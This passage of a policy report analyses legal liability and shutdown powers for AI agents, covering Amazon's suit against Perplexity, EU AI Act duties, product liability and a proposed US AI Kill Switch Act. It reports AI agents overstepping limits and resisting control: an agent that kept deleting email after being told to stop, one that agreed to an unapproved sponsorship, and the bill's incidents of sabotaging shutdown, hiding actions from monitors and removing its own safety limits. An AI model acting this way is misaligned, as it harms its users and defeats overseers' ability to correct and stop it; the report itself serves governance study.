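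This reading of "access" is sensible, but it makes the result depend on where a program runs, which is a poor guide to its safety. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that a company whose servers contact a website directly could still be liable. Meta's assistant, Muse, runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). The same purchase might therefore count as unauthorized access by Meta but not by Perplexity.

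The shop's agent also runs on a cloud server, but the shop rents the server, configures the agent and holds the marketplace account. A court would probably treat the shop as the party with access. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. If the marketplace brought such a claim against the shop, it would be suing its own customer.

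Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called Comet "uniquely reckless". MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected Amazon's latest request on 10 September and left the August ruling in place.

The case has returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a great deal if it concerns whether those servers contact Amazon directly, because the August ruling assumed that they do not. The contract claim may be simpler to argue because it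 doesn't depend on who "accessed" a computer, but Amazon would still have to show which contract Perplexity broke or caused its users to break.

### Security or advertising

Amazon blocked Meta's agent Muse on 20 September, after Meta declined to exclude Amazon from it. Constantin reports that Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and accept a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself, appears to store customers' credentials, and bypasses the personalised parts of its pages. Meta says passwords go into secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them.

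Other marketplaces have similar worries. According to Practical Ecommerce, eBay's user agreement prohibits "buy-for-me" agents without prior approval, and the company cites auction manipulation, fraud and mistaken orders. The shop's 120 boxes of paper are an example of a mistaken order. Fraud is also harder to detect when honest customers' activity looks automated, so marketplaces have good reason to want to know which buyers are agents.

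Boulos (2025) argues in the Lawfare essay *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights* that platforms use this power mainly for their own benefit. A feed or a pricing algorithm serves the company that runs it, whereas an agent loyal to its user could filter the feed as the user prefers or compare fares across airlines. If platforms can ban any software they dislike, they can ban the software that gives users more bargaining power. He gives the example of Salesforce, which owns the messaging service Slack and changed its terms to keep the AI search tool Glean from using Slack data.

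Boulos doubts that existing law can fix this. Antitrust law deals with monopolies, but denying access is common across the industry. Discrimination law doesn't help much when a ban applies to everyone. He therefore wants people to have a specific right to access their own data and the systems they depend on, whatever tool they use. Boulos is head of policy at Imbue, which builds tools for AI agents and would benefit from such a right.

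Amazon also has money at stake. It earned $68 billion from advertising last year, around 10 percent of its revenue, according to TechSpot. Advertisements have little effect on an agent that goes straight to the cheapest printer paper. Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

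Both sides are probably partly right, and a block looks the same whether it is meant to stop fraud or protect advertising. Amazon's demand for identification is reasonable, but a site can exclude an identified agent for any reason, which gives the maker of a safe agent a motive to hide it. Sites are more likely to get honest identification if they also limit their grounds for excluding agents.

### The economics of delegation rights

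In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask whether the platform, the user, or neither unconditionally should have the final say. They define a delegation right as an account holder's right to let an automated agent do what the holder may already do by hand. The user can withdraw the permission at any time. The agent acts under the user's identity and cannot exceed the user's rights, so a delegation right doesn't cover evading security or ignoring rate limits.

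Their model has a user, an agent maker and a platform. Each first invests in something worth much less outside the relationship. The user sets up a way of working with the agent, the maker adapts it to the site, and the platform improves its security. They then bargain over the gains, which the model divides by the Shapley value. This gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the three could join, so a party gets more if it could create more value without the others.

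An example with invented numbers shows how this affects investment. Suppose an agent creates $90 of value when all three parties cooperate, and nothing if any of them refuses. Each party's share is $30. Now suppose the user's new, protected right to delegate lets the user and the maker obtain $60 without the platform's cooperation. The platform then adds $30 if it joins last, which happens in a third of the possible orders, and nothing otherwise. Its share therefore falls to $10, and the other two get $40 each.

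The maker could spend $12 on an improvement that would raise all these values by a third. If the platform has a veto, the maker's share would rise by only $10, from $30 to $40, so the maker wouldn't invest. With the delegation right, its share would rise by about $13, from $40 to about $53, so it would. The improvement is worth $30 to the three parties together, so the veto prevents a worthwhile investment, a problem economists call hold-up.

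Unconditional delegation has a different drawback, because the maker does not bear all the harm its agent causes. Suppose the agent causes $9 of losses through fraud and leaked data, and the maker bears only $3. A $5 safeguard would prevent the full $9 loss, but the maker has no financial reason to buy it.

Zhang and Xu propose "certified delegation". A platform could not refuse an agent merely for being automated if the agent met verifiable standards for matters such as user authorization, security, audit records and rate limits. The platform could still exclude any agent that failed to meet them. In the example, certification would raise the maker's share from $30 to $40, so the maker would buy the $5 safeguard. The platform's share would fall from $30 to $10, which helps explain why a platform might oppose even safe agents.

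They don't think one rule suits every site. Shopping agents save people a lot of searching, so the case for delegation is fairly strong. On a closed social network, an agent that reads its user's messages also reads what other people wrote, so the case for platform control is stronger. Certification does better than both alternatives in their simulations, but they chose the values themselves and present the results as illustrations, not as estimates of any real dispute.

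The effect of certification would depend on who runs it. If marketplaces wrote the standard, they could make it so demanding that they regained their veto. An independent body might charge more than the volunteers who wrote the shop's harness can afford. The certificate would also need renewing whenever the agent changed significantly. The marketplace could still stop the duplicate orders, because an agent that breaks its limits would lose its protection.

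### Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for agents, had the opposite policy and invited them in. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it in January 2026, and Meta bought it in March. People could read the site, but only agents were supposed to post.

Moltbook could block an agent's account, but the program would keep running on its owner's computer, with access to whatever email or files it could reach. The owner could stop it altogether. Moltbook also had an unusual power to modify agents, because its joining instructions required each one to fetch a file from the site every few hours and follow the instructions in it. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that anyone who controlled the site could therefore send new instructions to all of these agents.

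Moltbook could not tell whether an "agent" was an AI system or a person with a script. In February, the security firm Wiz found that outsiders could read and alter the site's database, which exposed the keys to the agents' accounts. A stranger could have posted as any agent, so blocking one for an abusive post might have punished the wrong owner. Wiz also counted about 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, and found no limit on how fast somebody could register more.

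Schlicht told NBC News that his own AI agent ran much of Moltbook, deleting spam and quietly restricting abusive accounts. The site therefore had some moderation, but it left much of that work to a system with the same kinds of weakness as the agents it supervised.

The site's operator chose to admit agents on these terms and should be able to explain that choice. The operator did not write the posts, and checking each one by hand would probably have ended the experiment, but it controlled registration and could have capped the number of agents per owner, required a working contact address, and had a person handle complaints. Such decisions would appear in Mukherjee and Chang's graph as arrows from the site's operator. The owners remain responsible for releasing their agents, while the site's operator is accountable for the missing limits and the exposed keys.

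### What the operator of a suspended agent is owed

A platform can suspend an agent by mistake, and even a justified suspension can do damage if the operator doesn't know about it. With notice, the operator can stop the agent from retrying and make other arrangements. If the platform also gives its reasons, the operator can find the fault more easily, and an appeal gives the platform a chance to correct a mistake.

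Large companies usually get notice before a platform acts against their agents. Amazon contacted Perplexity several times before suing, and asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse before blocking the agent. Muse's users got a pop-up with the message, quoted by Constantin, that access by "an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". This gives customers a reason for the block but no instructions for getting the agent authorized.

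Platforms' standard terms offer account holders limited protection against exclusion. Amazon's US conditions allow it to close accounts and cancel orders at its sole discretion. Its cloud business, AWS, agrees to notify customers when it suspends them, but can suspend them immediately if it sees a security risk. GitHub's terms let it suspend an account with or without notice, though it does consider appeals. For automated accounts, GitHub also requires a human to accept the terms, provide a valid email address and take responsibility for what the account does. This rule is useful only if somebody enforces it, as Shambaugh's trouble in finding MJ Rathbun's operator showed.

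European Union law offers more protection. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that suspends an account over illegal content or content that breaks its terms must generally give specific reasons. All but small platforms must also accept complaints for at least six months, and cannot let software alone decide them. The duty to give reasons applies only if the platform has the user's contact details, so an anonymous operator may lose this protection. The rules mainly concern what users post or list for sale, and it is unclear whether they would help a shop suspended for ordering too much paper.

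Owners should also have fair notice of a site's rules before anything goes wrong. If an agent accepts the site's terms by itself, its owner may not learn of a rule until the agent has broken it. In *Building Responsible AI Agents*, Melcher, Culp and Harned advise developers to have the agent pause and show the terms to a human, or at least keep a record of what it accepted. They also recommend that agents identify themselves and honour rate limits, and they note that it remains unsettled how liability is divided among developers, platforms and users.

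When an agent is doing damage, a platform should be able to act at once, without waiting for an appeal, provided that it restricts the agent no more than necessary, explains the restriction immediately, and has a person available to review it. The review must also be quick, because a shop that cannot buy stock for a week may lose more than its agent would have cost it.

### The marketplace and the duplicate orders

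The marketplace has to set its rule for suspending accounts before it knows which customers have faulty agents. Suppose that on a typical night ten shops each place six identical orders within half an hour, and nine of the shops want the goods. If the marketplace suspends all ten accounts until morning, it spares the shop with the faulty agent another 114 orders, worth $34,200. But if each of the other nine shops loses $1,000 in business, the suspension costs them $9,000 in total.

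It would be better to leave the accounts open and hold only the seventh and later identical orders until somebody confirms them. This saves the faulty shop the same $34,200. The other nine each have to answer a message and may get a late delivery if they miss it.

The message has to reach a person, because if the marketplace emails an address the agent can read, the agent may confirm the orders itself, since its records still show that the shop needs paper. A call to the emergency number avoids this. If nobody answers, the orders stay on hold, and the owner can log in at eight, read why they were held, and release or cancel them. The owner would still have to pay for or return the first six orders, which cost $1,800, because the two-hour free cancellation period would have passed.

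A complete ban on agents would probably protect the shop less than admitting agents that identify themselves and supply an emergency number. Under a ban, the owner might run the agent anyway and disguise it as a human buyer, and the marketplace would then find it harder to distinguish a fault from a busy evening. If agents identify themselves, the marketplace can apply stricter limits to their orders without bothering human customers. An owner who registered the agent could reasonably complain if the marketplace ignored its own limits and let all 120 orders through, but an owner who had hidden it would have a much weaker complaint.

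## Legal duties and liability of developers and operators

The owner can get money back only if a law or a contract supports the complaint, and most of the new law on AI deals with other problems. The EU AI Act places detailed duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems, which do not include purchasing agents. Under Europe's new rules on defective products, people can claim compensation for injuries and damaged belongings, but businesses cannot claim for unwanted paper. The dispute therefore falls under ordinary contract law, and the shop probably has to pay for what its agent bought.

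### A recruiting agent under the EU AI Act

Suppose the shop is in the EU and also buys an agent that the Act's duties do cover: a recruiting agent that reads job applications and passes the best ones to the owner. Annex III of the Act lists filtering job applications as a high-risk use, along with credit scoring and marking students' work. The vendor that sells the agent under its own name is the "provider", and the shop is the "deployer". Suppose the agent then starts rejecting every applicant over fifty.

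Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text of the Act. Article 14 requires the vendor to design the agent so that people can oversee it while it runs, override its output, and interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The agent must then stop in a safe state. A recruiting agent, for example, might leave half-read applications in the queue instead of rejecting them. The vendor can build these measures in or specify measures for the deployer to set up, and they need only be "appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 requires that the deployer be able to stop the agent, but it does not require the vendor to keep a stop button of its own.

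Article 26 requires the shop to follow the vendor's instructions, assign oversight to people with enough competence, training and authority, monitor the agent, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the shop has reason to think that using the agent as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the vendor and the authorities without undue delay. Age discrimination affects fundamental rights, so the shop must suspend use once somebody notices the pattern. If the owner does not notice because they never look at the rejections, the shop has failed in its duty to monitor the agent.

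In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg (2026) share Matthias's doubt that people can follow a fast system in real time. They propose a mandatory review schedule for high-risk agents, with a minimum frequency and a written record of each review. For the recruiting agent, a weekly comparison of accepted and rejected applicants would probably reveal the problem.

Under Article 20, a vendor with reason to think that its agent breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform its customers. Withdrawal, as the Act defines it, only keeps the agent from reaching new customers. If 200 other companies already use the agent, their copies can go on rejecting older applicants. A recall includes taking those copies out of service or disabling them, but Article 20 does not expressly require the vendor to be able to do this remotely.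 A vendor whose software runs on its customers' computers may only be able to tell them to stop using it.

### How a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, the shop can unintentionally take on the vendor's duties by putting its own name on a high-risk system or making a "substantial modification" to one. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

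If the owner adds a line to the instructions asking for applicants who can work on Saturdays, that probably has no legal effect. But if the owner removes the screen that lets a person override a rejection, the agent may no longer comply with Article 14, and the shop probably becomes its provider. The vendor is then no longer the provider of that system, though it generally has to give the shop documentation, technical access and information about known faults. A vendor that expects to replace the model every few months can include those replacements in its original assessment, so that they don't count as substantial modifications.

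A deployer can also become a provider by giving an ordinary agent a high-risk purpose. According to Hacker and Holweg, a general-purpose agent is not high-risk merely because somebody could use it for hiring. But if the owner uses the purchasing agent to screen CVs, the shop becomes the provider of a high-risk recruiting system and must account for the data behind a model it did not train. Hacker and Holweg point out that lawmakers removed the developers of general-purpose models from the parties that must help a new provider, which makes compliance almost impossible. They want to restore the developers' duty to help.

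### What authorities can order, and from when

Article 79 lets a national market surveillance authority, which checks the safety of products on sale, investigate an AI system if it has sufficient reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the Act, the authority must order the responsible company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company doesn't take adequate action, the authority can itself restrict or recall the system. Under Article 82, the authority can also demand changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous.

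Fifteen working days is a reasonable deadline for a faulty household appliance, but an agent that acts every five minutes, like the shop's, can take more than 6,000 actions in those three weeks. The authority may set a shorter deadline, and should do so in urgent cases.

For some agents, the EU's AI Office has this role instead. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the office now exclusively supervises systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company. This includes ChatGPT Agent, because OpenAI makes both the model and the harness. A business that merely uses ChatGPT Agent remains under its national authority, which can ask the AI Office to look into OpenAI. The office then has up to four months to reply whether it will use its powers.

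The duties in Articles 14, 20, 25 and 26 do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that the EU adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to countries being slow to set up the bodies that check compliance.

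Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A vendor that starts selling its recruiting agent in November 2027 therefore has a reason to leave the design alone, even if a change would make the agent easier to stop. Article 79 has applied since August 2026, but authorities have few requirements to enforce against a recruiting agent until December 2027. Until then, rejected applicants can rely on ordinary discrimination law.

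### Agents outside the high-risk rules

Most agents that shop, book or write code are not high-risk. Hacker and Holweg class an agent that books flights or restaurant tables as "limited-risk", and the shop's purchasing agent is similar. They also discuss an agent that writes security updates and installs them on laptops worldwide. It fits none of the high-risk categories, although one mistake could disable many computers.

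The Digital Omnibus excluded some other agents by narrowing the definition of "safety component". Software that only provides convenience, automation or efficiency no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Even an agent used in recruitment may be exempt if it performs a narrow procedural task, such as renaming files, and does not profile people.

The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from a deployer's duties. If MJ Rathbun's operator was running the agent as a hobby, the Act would not have required that person to monitor or suspend it, even if it had been high-risk.

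Some transparency duties apply to agents of every kind. Providers must make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious. But Hacker and Holweg think an agent that only sends an email does not have to disclose that it is an AI, because the recipient isn't interacting with it directly. On this reading, the paper supplier who received an email every five minutes had no right to be told that an AI was writing. Older systems that generate text, images, audio or video must meet the Act's transparency rules for such content by 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

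The AI Act therefore does not require the purchasing agent to have a stop button. This is defensible for an agent that can mainly waste its owner's money, because the owner has good reason to install one, but it is harder to defend for the agent that updates other people's laptops.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The AI Act sets duties but does not provide compensation. Liability, the legal obligation to compensate for harm, comes from other laws, including the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but need not show that the manufacturer was careless.

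Under the Directive, software now counts as a product, whether it runs on the customer's own device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The definition that DataGuidance quotes also includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, so a shop that assembles its own agent could be a manufacturer too. The Directive does not apply to free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which protects the volunteers who wrote the shop's harness. However, a company that builds their harness into a product and sells it can be liable for a bug the volunteers introduced.

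A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, regardless of how well it does its job. A long list of warnings does not make an unsafe product safe. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm from that behaviour, even if the agent learned it after the sale.

The Directive compensates only natural persons, not companies, for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work, any data used for work, and pure economic loss, which is a loss of money without injury or damage. The shop therefore cannot use the Directive to recover any of its $36,000, and a consumer whose agent bought 120 boxes of paper could not recover the money either. If the agent had instead erased its owner's family photos, the owner might have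 a claim for the cost of restoring them.

### Why the power to update extends liability

European law used to judge a product mainly by its condition when the manufacturer put it on the market. Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, explains that the new Directive relaxes this approach to account for the control manufacturers keep afterwards. A product remains within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, either itself or through another company.

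A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect arose only after the product went on sale. According to the *EU product liability directive 101 chart*, this defence fails if the defect came from software, an update, a missing update, a connected service or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control.

Suppose a family buys a household agent that controls a connected oven, as in Perez's scenario. The agent is safe when they buy it in January 2027, but in 2029 it lets the oven overheat, and a fire damages the kitchen. The legal result depends on what caused the failure.

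| Cause of the fire | Within the maker's control? | Can the maker argue that the defect arose later? |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's own update removed a temperature check | Yes | No |
| The maker could have sent a necessary safety update but did not | Yes | No |
| Another company's add-on, which the maker had approved | Yes | No |
| Another company's add-on, which the maker had merely not prohibited | No | Probably |
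| A change in the family's other software, when the maker had no means of updating the agent | No | Probably |

In the case of the missing update, the maker is liable because it kept the power to fix the agent after the sale but did nothing before the fire. The law here accepts the argument that power creates a duty, but only for manufacturers and only for safety.

The power can also make liability last longer. A claim normally expires ten years after the product went on the market. If somebody substantially modifies the product, a new ten-year period begins for the modified version, and a software update can be a substantial modification. If the maker gives the oven agent a major new function in 2032, a claim about the modified agent could succeed until 2042 instead of expiring in 2037.

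If a different company, such as a kitchen firm, rewrites the agent to control gas hobs without the original maker's involvement and sells the result, it becomes liable as a manufacturer. It can avoid liability for a defect in a part it did not change. The original maker may still be liable for its own part, whereas under Article 25 of the AI Act the original provider would no longer count as the provider. If both companies are liable for $20,000 of damage to a family, the family can claim the whole amount from either one, which must then recover a share from the other.

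A maker might try to avoid this by selling agents that it cannot update. But it then couldn't fix security holes, and the Directive allows a court to find a product defective because of poor cybersecurity. For most makers, it is probably cheaper to keep the ability to update their agents and use it promptly.

### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. Such a defendant cannot use the system's autonomous operation as a standalone defence (Yao, 2026, *Acting with AI*).

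Suppose the paper supplier is in California and sues the shop because the agent's emails jammed the supplier's order desk for a day. The shop cannot argue in its defense that the agent decided to send them. The supplier still has to prove its case, which may include showing that the shop was careless and that the emails caused a loss. The shop can argue that the loss had another cause, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault.

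A defendant may regain much of the defense that AB 316 removed by presenting Matthias's claim about unpredictable machines as a point about foreseeability. Yao discusses other scholars' reply that courts should ask whether the kind of failure was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. Repeated actions after a restart are a known kind of failure, so the shop would probably lose this argument. Yao adds that even a broad test of foreseeability doesn't settle how to divide the blame between a user and a developer, and neither does AB 316.

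### Whether the shop has to pay for the orders

The marketplace is claiming payment from the shop, so the main question is whether the agent's orders bind the shop. Hacker and Holweg describe a long-standing approach in contract law that treats an electronic agent's statements as those of whoever deployed it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information its website chatbot gave a customer about bereavement fares, although the airline had tried to present the chatbot as separate from itself.

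An instruction such as "spend no more than $1,000 a night" may not help the shop, because the marketplace never saw it. Hacker and Holweg compare this with company law, where private limits on a director's authority generally do not bind outsiders. EU consumers can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days, but businesses have no such general right, so the shop depends on the marketplace's own returns policy.

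Rules on mistakes might spare the shop from paying the full amount. These rules differ between countries, but courts are often reluctant to enforce a contract against someone whose mistake the other side knew about. If the owner reported the fault to the marketplace at one in the morning and the marketplace kept accepting orders, the shop would have a strong argument against paying for the 84 orders that followed, but a weak one against paying for the first 36.

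### Suspension rights, caps and indemnities

The shop's suppliers might share the loss if they caused it, but their contracts usually limit how much they pay. In 2025, the business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic capped each company's liability at roughly what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. If the shop pays $50 a month for its model, the cap is $600, so the shop would still bear $35,400 of the loss even if the model alone caused the duplicate orders. The licence on a free harness typically excludes all liability, as far as the law allows.

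A liability cap can be fair, because a developer that charges $50 a month cannot insure every customer against anything an agent might do with a payment card, and a shop can limit its own spending more cheaply. The case for a cap is weaker when only the developer could have prevented the loss, for instance if it changed the model without notice. A large customer can negotiate a higher cap for such cases, but a small shop usually has to accept the standard terms.

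The Product Liability Directive overrides these limits for the people it protects, because a company cannot limit or exclude its liability under the Directive by contract (Product Law Perspective, 2026). The family with the burnt kitchen can therefore claim in full, whatever terms it accepted when it installed the agent.

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, usually from claims by third parties. In 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic promised to indemnify business customers against certain copyright claims over the models' output. Those promises do not cover losses from unwanted paper. Customers often agree in return to indemnify the developer against claims arising from their use of the service. If the paper supplier sued the model developer over the emails, the shop might therefore have to cover the developer's losses.

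Contracts can also determine how quickly an agent stops. Standard terms usually let a vendor suspend a customer, but a customer may have no right to have an agent stopped within a fixed time. This matters little to the shop, which runs its own harness. But suppose it had bought a ready-made purchasing agent that ran on the vendor's servers, and the owner noticed the fault at 11 p.m. and called the vendor. If the contract required the vendor to stop the agent within 15 minutes, the agent would have placed 15 orders worth $4,500. If the vendor didn't answer until 9 a.m., the agent could have placed 132 orders worth $39,600. The owner could still freeze the card, as long as the vendor didn't hold the payment details.

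A customer buying such an agent should therefore ask for the right to suspend it at any time without penalty, and for a button or staffed phone number for doing so. The contract should require the vendor to also disable scheduled tasks and sub-agents, and to preserve the logs. It should specify who can restart the agent. A vendor that refuses to stop the agent promptly on request should at least accept a higher cap on its liability for losses that occur after the request.

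Article 25 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless they supply general-purpose models. The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms free of charge, which would help small companies without lawyers.

### Proposals for dividing liability

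Yao wants courts to focus on how a person and an agent divided the planning. If the person controls each step, the agent is a tool, and the usual rules on defective products apply. If the person sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, the two are planning together, and courts can borrow from the rules on independent contractors and professional advice. If the agent does something the person could not reasonably have endorsed, it has drifted, which Yao compares to an employee leaving work to run a private errand. Employers are normally not liable for such errands.

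One of Yao's cases involves Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. His instructions covered arranging access, but the agent never asked him to approve the sponsorship. Yao would use the log of their interaction to find the point at which the agent departed from the plan. Mukherjee and Chang's graph places more weight on what the developer built into the system beforehand.

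Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for the developer's duty of care. It has four parts, which in the shop's case might work as follows:

- **Constraint verification.** The agent checks each order against the owner's limits.
- **Epistemic transparency.** It makes clear when it is unsure whether an earlier order went through.
- **Runtime grounding.** It checks with the owner before it continues on a course that the owner has not approved.
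- **Forensic logging.** It keeps a record from which a court can reconstruct what happened.

An agent that met this standard would very likely have stopped after the second identical order. The standard is harder to apply to the shop's actual agent, because the volunteers who developed its harness never sold the shop anything. The comparison with an errand is also unlikely to help the shop, because the agent's job was to buy paper, and a court might well decide that it did that job badly rather than departing from it. The shop also keeps the log, so a court would need some assurance that nobody had edited it.

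To limit what AI agents can commit their owners to, Hacker and Holweg propose a statutory list of transactions that no agent may conclude, or that need extra safeguards. The list could include selling a company's core assets, changing its corporate structure, and making commitments above a fixed value, such as 1 million euros. German law already sets a similar limit on human agents, who cannot sell a whole business even if they have general authority over it. The list would protect a company from a catastrophic mistake, or from a stranger who tricks its agent into signing away a building, but it would not have stopped a small purchase such as a $300 order.

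Their "authority traffic light" would help the shop more. Each agent would carry a standard label showing what it may agree to, with a colour for people and a signed, machine-readable version for other software. Any limit that the other side knew or should have known about would bind that side. If the shop's agent had carried a limit of $1,000 a night, the first three orders would have been valid and the other 117, worth $35,100, would not. The marketplace would have a strong reason to check the label before accepting an order. The label resembles the delegation record described earlier, but ignoring the label would have a legal consequence.

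Hacker and Holweg also consider whether widely used "base agents", such as the one that updates laptops, need their own rules. Dealing with a risk once, at its source, would be more efficient than leaving it to every company that builds on the agent. But much of the risk comes from the underlying model, which the AI Act already regulates, and another layer of duties would burden small companies. They conclude that such rules are not very urgent. That seems right for purchasing agents, but less so for agents that can change software on other people's machines, because those people have no contract that would let them demand a stop button.

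The traffic light seems the most useful of these ideas for everyday purchases, because it settles who bears the loss before anyone places an order. Yao's standard is better suited to harm to outsiders, such as the attack on Shambaugh, who had no chance to check a label.

### Who owes what for the purchasing agent

The table shows how current law and typical contract terms apply to the shop, assuming that the shop runs its own agent, as in the main example, and that the new Directive covers the agent. National laws differ, so some entries are only likely results.

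| Who owes | To whom | What | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Marketplace | Payment for the 120 orders, up to $36,000 | Cancellations, returns, and orders the marketplace knew were mistakes |
| Shop | Paper supplier | Compensation, if the shop was careless and the emails caused a loss | The supplier has to prove its case; in California, the shop cannot rely on the agent's autonomy alone |
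| Marketplace | Shop | Refunds and cancellations under its own terms | The terms may leave it wide discretion |
| Card issuer | Shop | Prompt cancellation of the token on request | Probably nothing for charges made before the request |
| Cloud company | Shop | A working server, and a way to switch it off | No general duty to watch for duplicate orders; a liability cap |
| Model developer | Shop | The service it promised, including any agreed notice of changes | A liability cap, $600 in the example |
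| Harness authors | Shop | Probably nothing | They gave the software away under a licence that excludes liability |
| Shop, and possibly the model developer | A person whom a defect in the agent injures | Compensation under the Product Liability Directive, without proof of carelessness | No compensation for purely financial loss or damage to business property |
| Shop | Market surveillance authority | Cooperation if the authority investigates the agent | Only if the agent may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights |

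## Government orders to suspend or shut down AI systems

An EU market surveillance authority can order a company to fix or recall a dangerous AI system. In the United States, no federal law written for AI lets an official order a company to stop a running model or requires the company to be able to stop it. Several members of Congress want to change this. The most detailed proposal is H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI named its own models as the source of the Hugging Face intrusion. The US government had already used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models.

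### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in a 13 July draft published by Rep. Ted Lieu, would give the main powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the same thresholds, reporting deadline and fines in the introduced version.

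The bill covers only AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. The company must also run the system or a product that incorporates it, offer it to others online, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The shop and the volunteers who wrote its harness are far below these thresholds. A large company that sells agents built on someone else's model could meet them.

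If each model counts as a separate technology, the revenue test could leave a new model uncovered until the year after its release. Suppose a developer releases a model in March 2027 and earns $3 billion from it by December. Because the model earned nothing in 2026, the bill would not cover it until January 2028, and by then the developer may have replaced it. The department could close this gap, because the bill requires it to update the definitions by rule every year.

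Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to require each covered company to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- stop the model from producing output, which the bill calls "inference";
- end users' access to the system;
- suspend an account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as a risk;
- shut the system down.

The ability to suspend a single account would be the right one to use for the duplicate orders, since it would not affect other customers. The bill's definition of an AI system includes software that uses AI to act autonomously, so it covers agents that a company hosts as well as models on their own. However, a model developer still could not stop a harness running on the shop's own server.

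The department must also consider requiring milder measures for milder risks, though the final rules could leave them out. These measures include slowing the model down, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version, which might let the shop's agent keep running on last year's model. Within 180 days, the department would publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, so companies might have to build their switches three months before they see the government's advice.

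The Secretary's power to give orders depends on a "covered incident", which means any of the following outside testing:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism.
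- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario". Examples include changing its own safety restrictions, or getting access to its own weights, without permission.

The bill sets a minimum threshold only for deaths and damage. An agent that hides a failed software test from a monitor has concealed an action, even if the only result is a bug in a small company's website. Yue's email agent, which kept deleting messages after she typed "STOP OPENCLAW", may or may not have interfered with an instruction to shut down. Broad definitions make sense for incident reports because near misses are worth studying. They are harder to justify as grounds for an emergency order, although the bill requires the order to be proportionate to the incident.

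### One order from start to finish

Suppose thousands of businesses, including the shop, use a model that the bill covers. On 2 March the model's developer learns that an agent at an electricity company has removed one of its own safety limits. Nobody is hurt, but the Secretary eventually orders the developer to shut the model down.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 March | The developer learns of the incident |
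| 17 March | Last day for the developer to report it |
| 18 March, 9 a.m. | The Secretary gives the order, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
| As soon as practicable | The developer stops the model, preserves its weights and records, notifies users, and confirms that it has obeyed; the department then checks |
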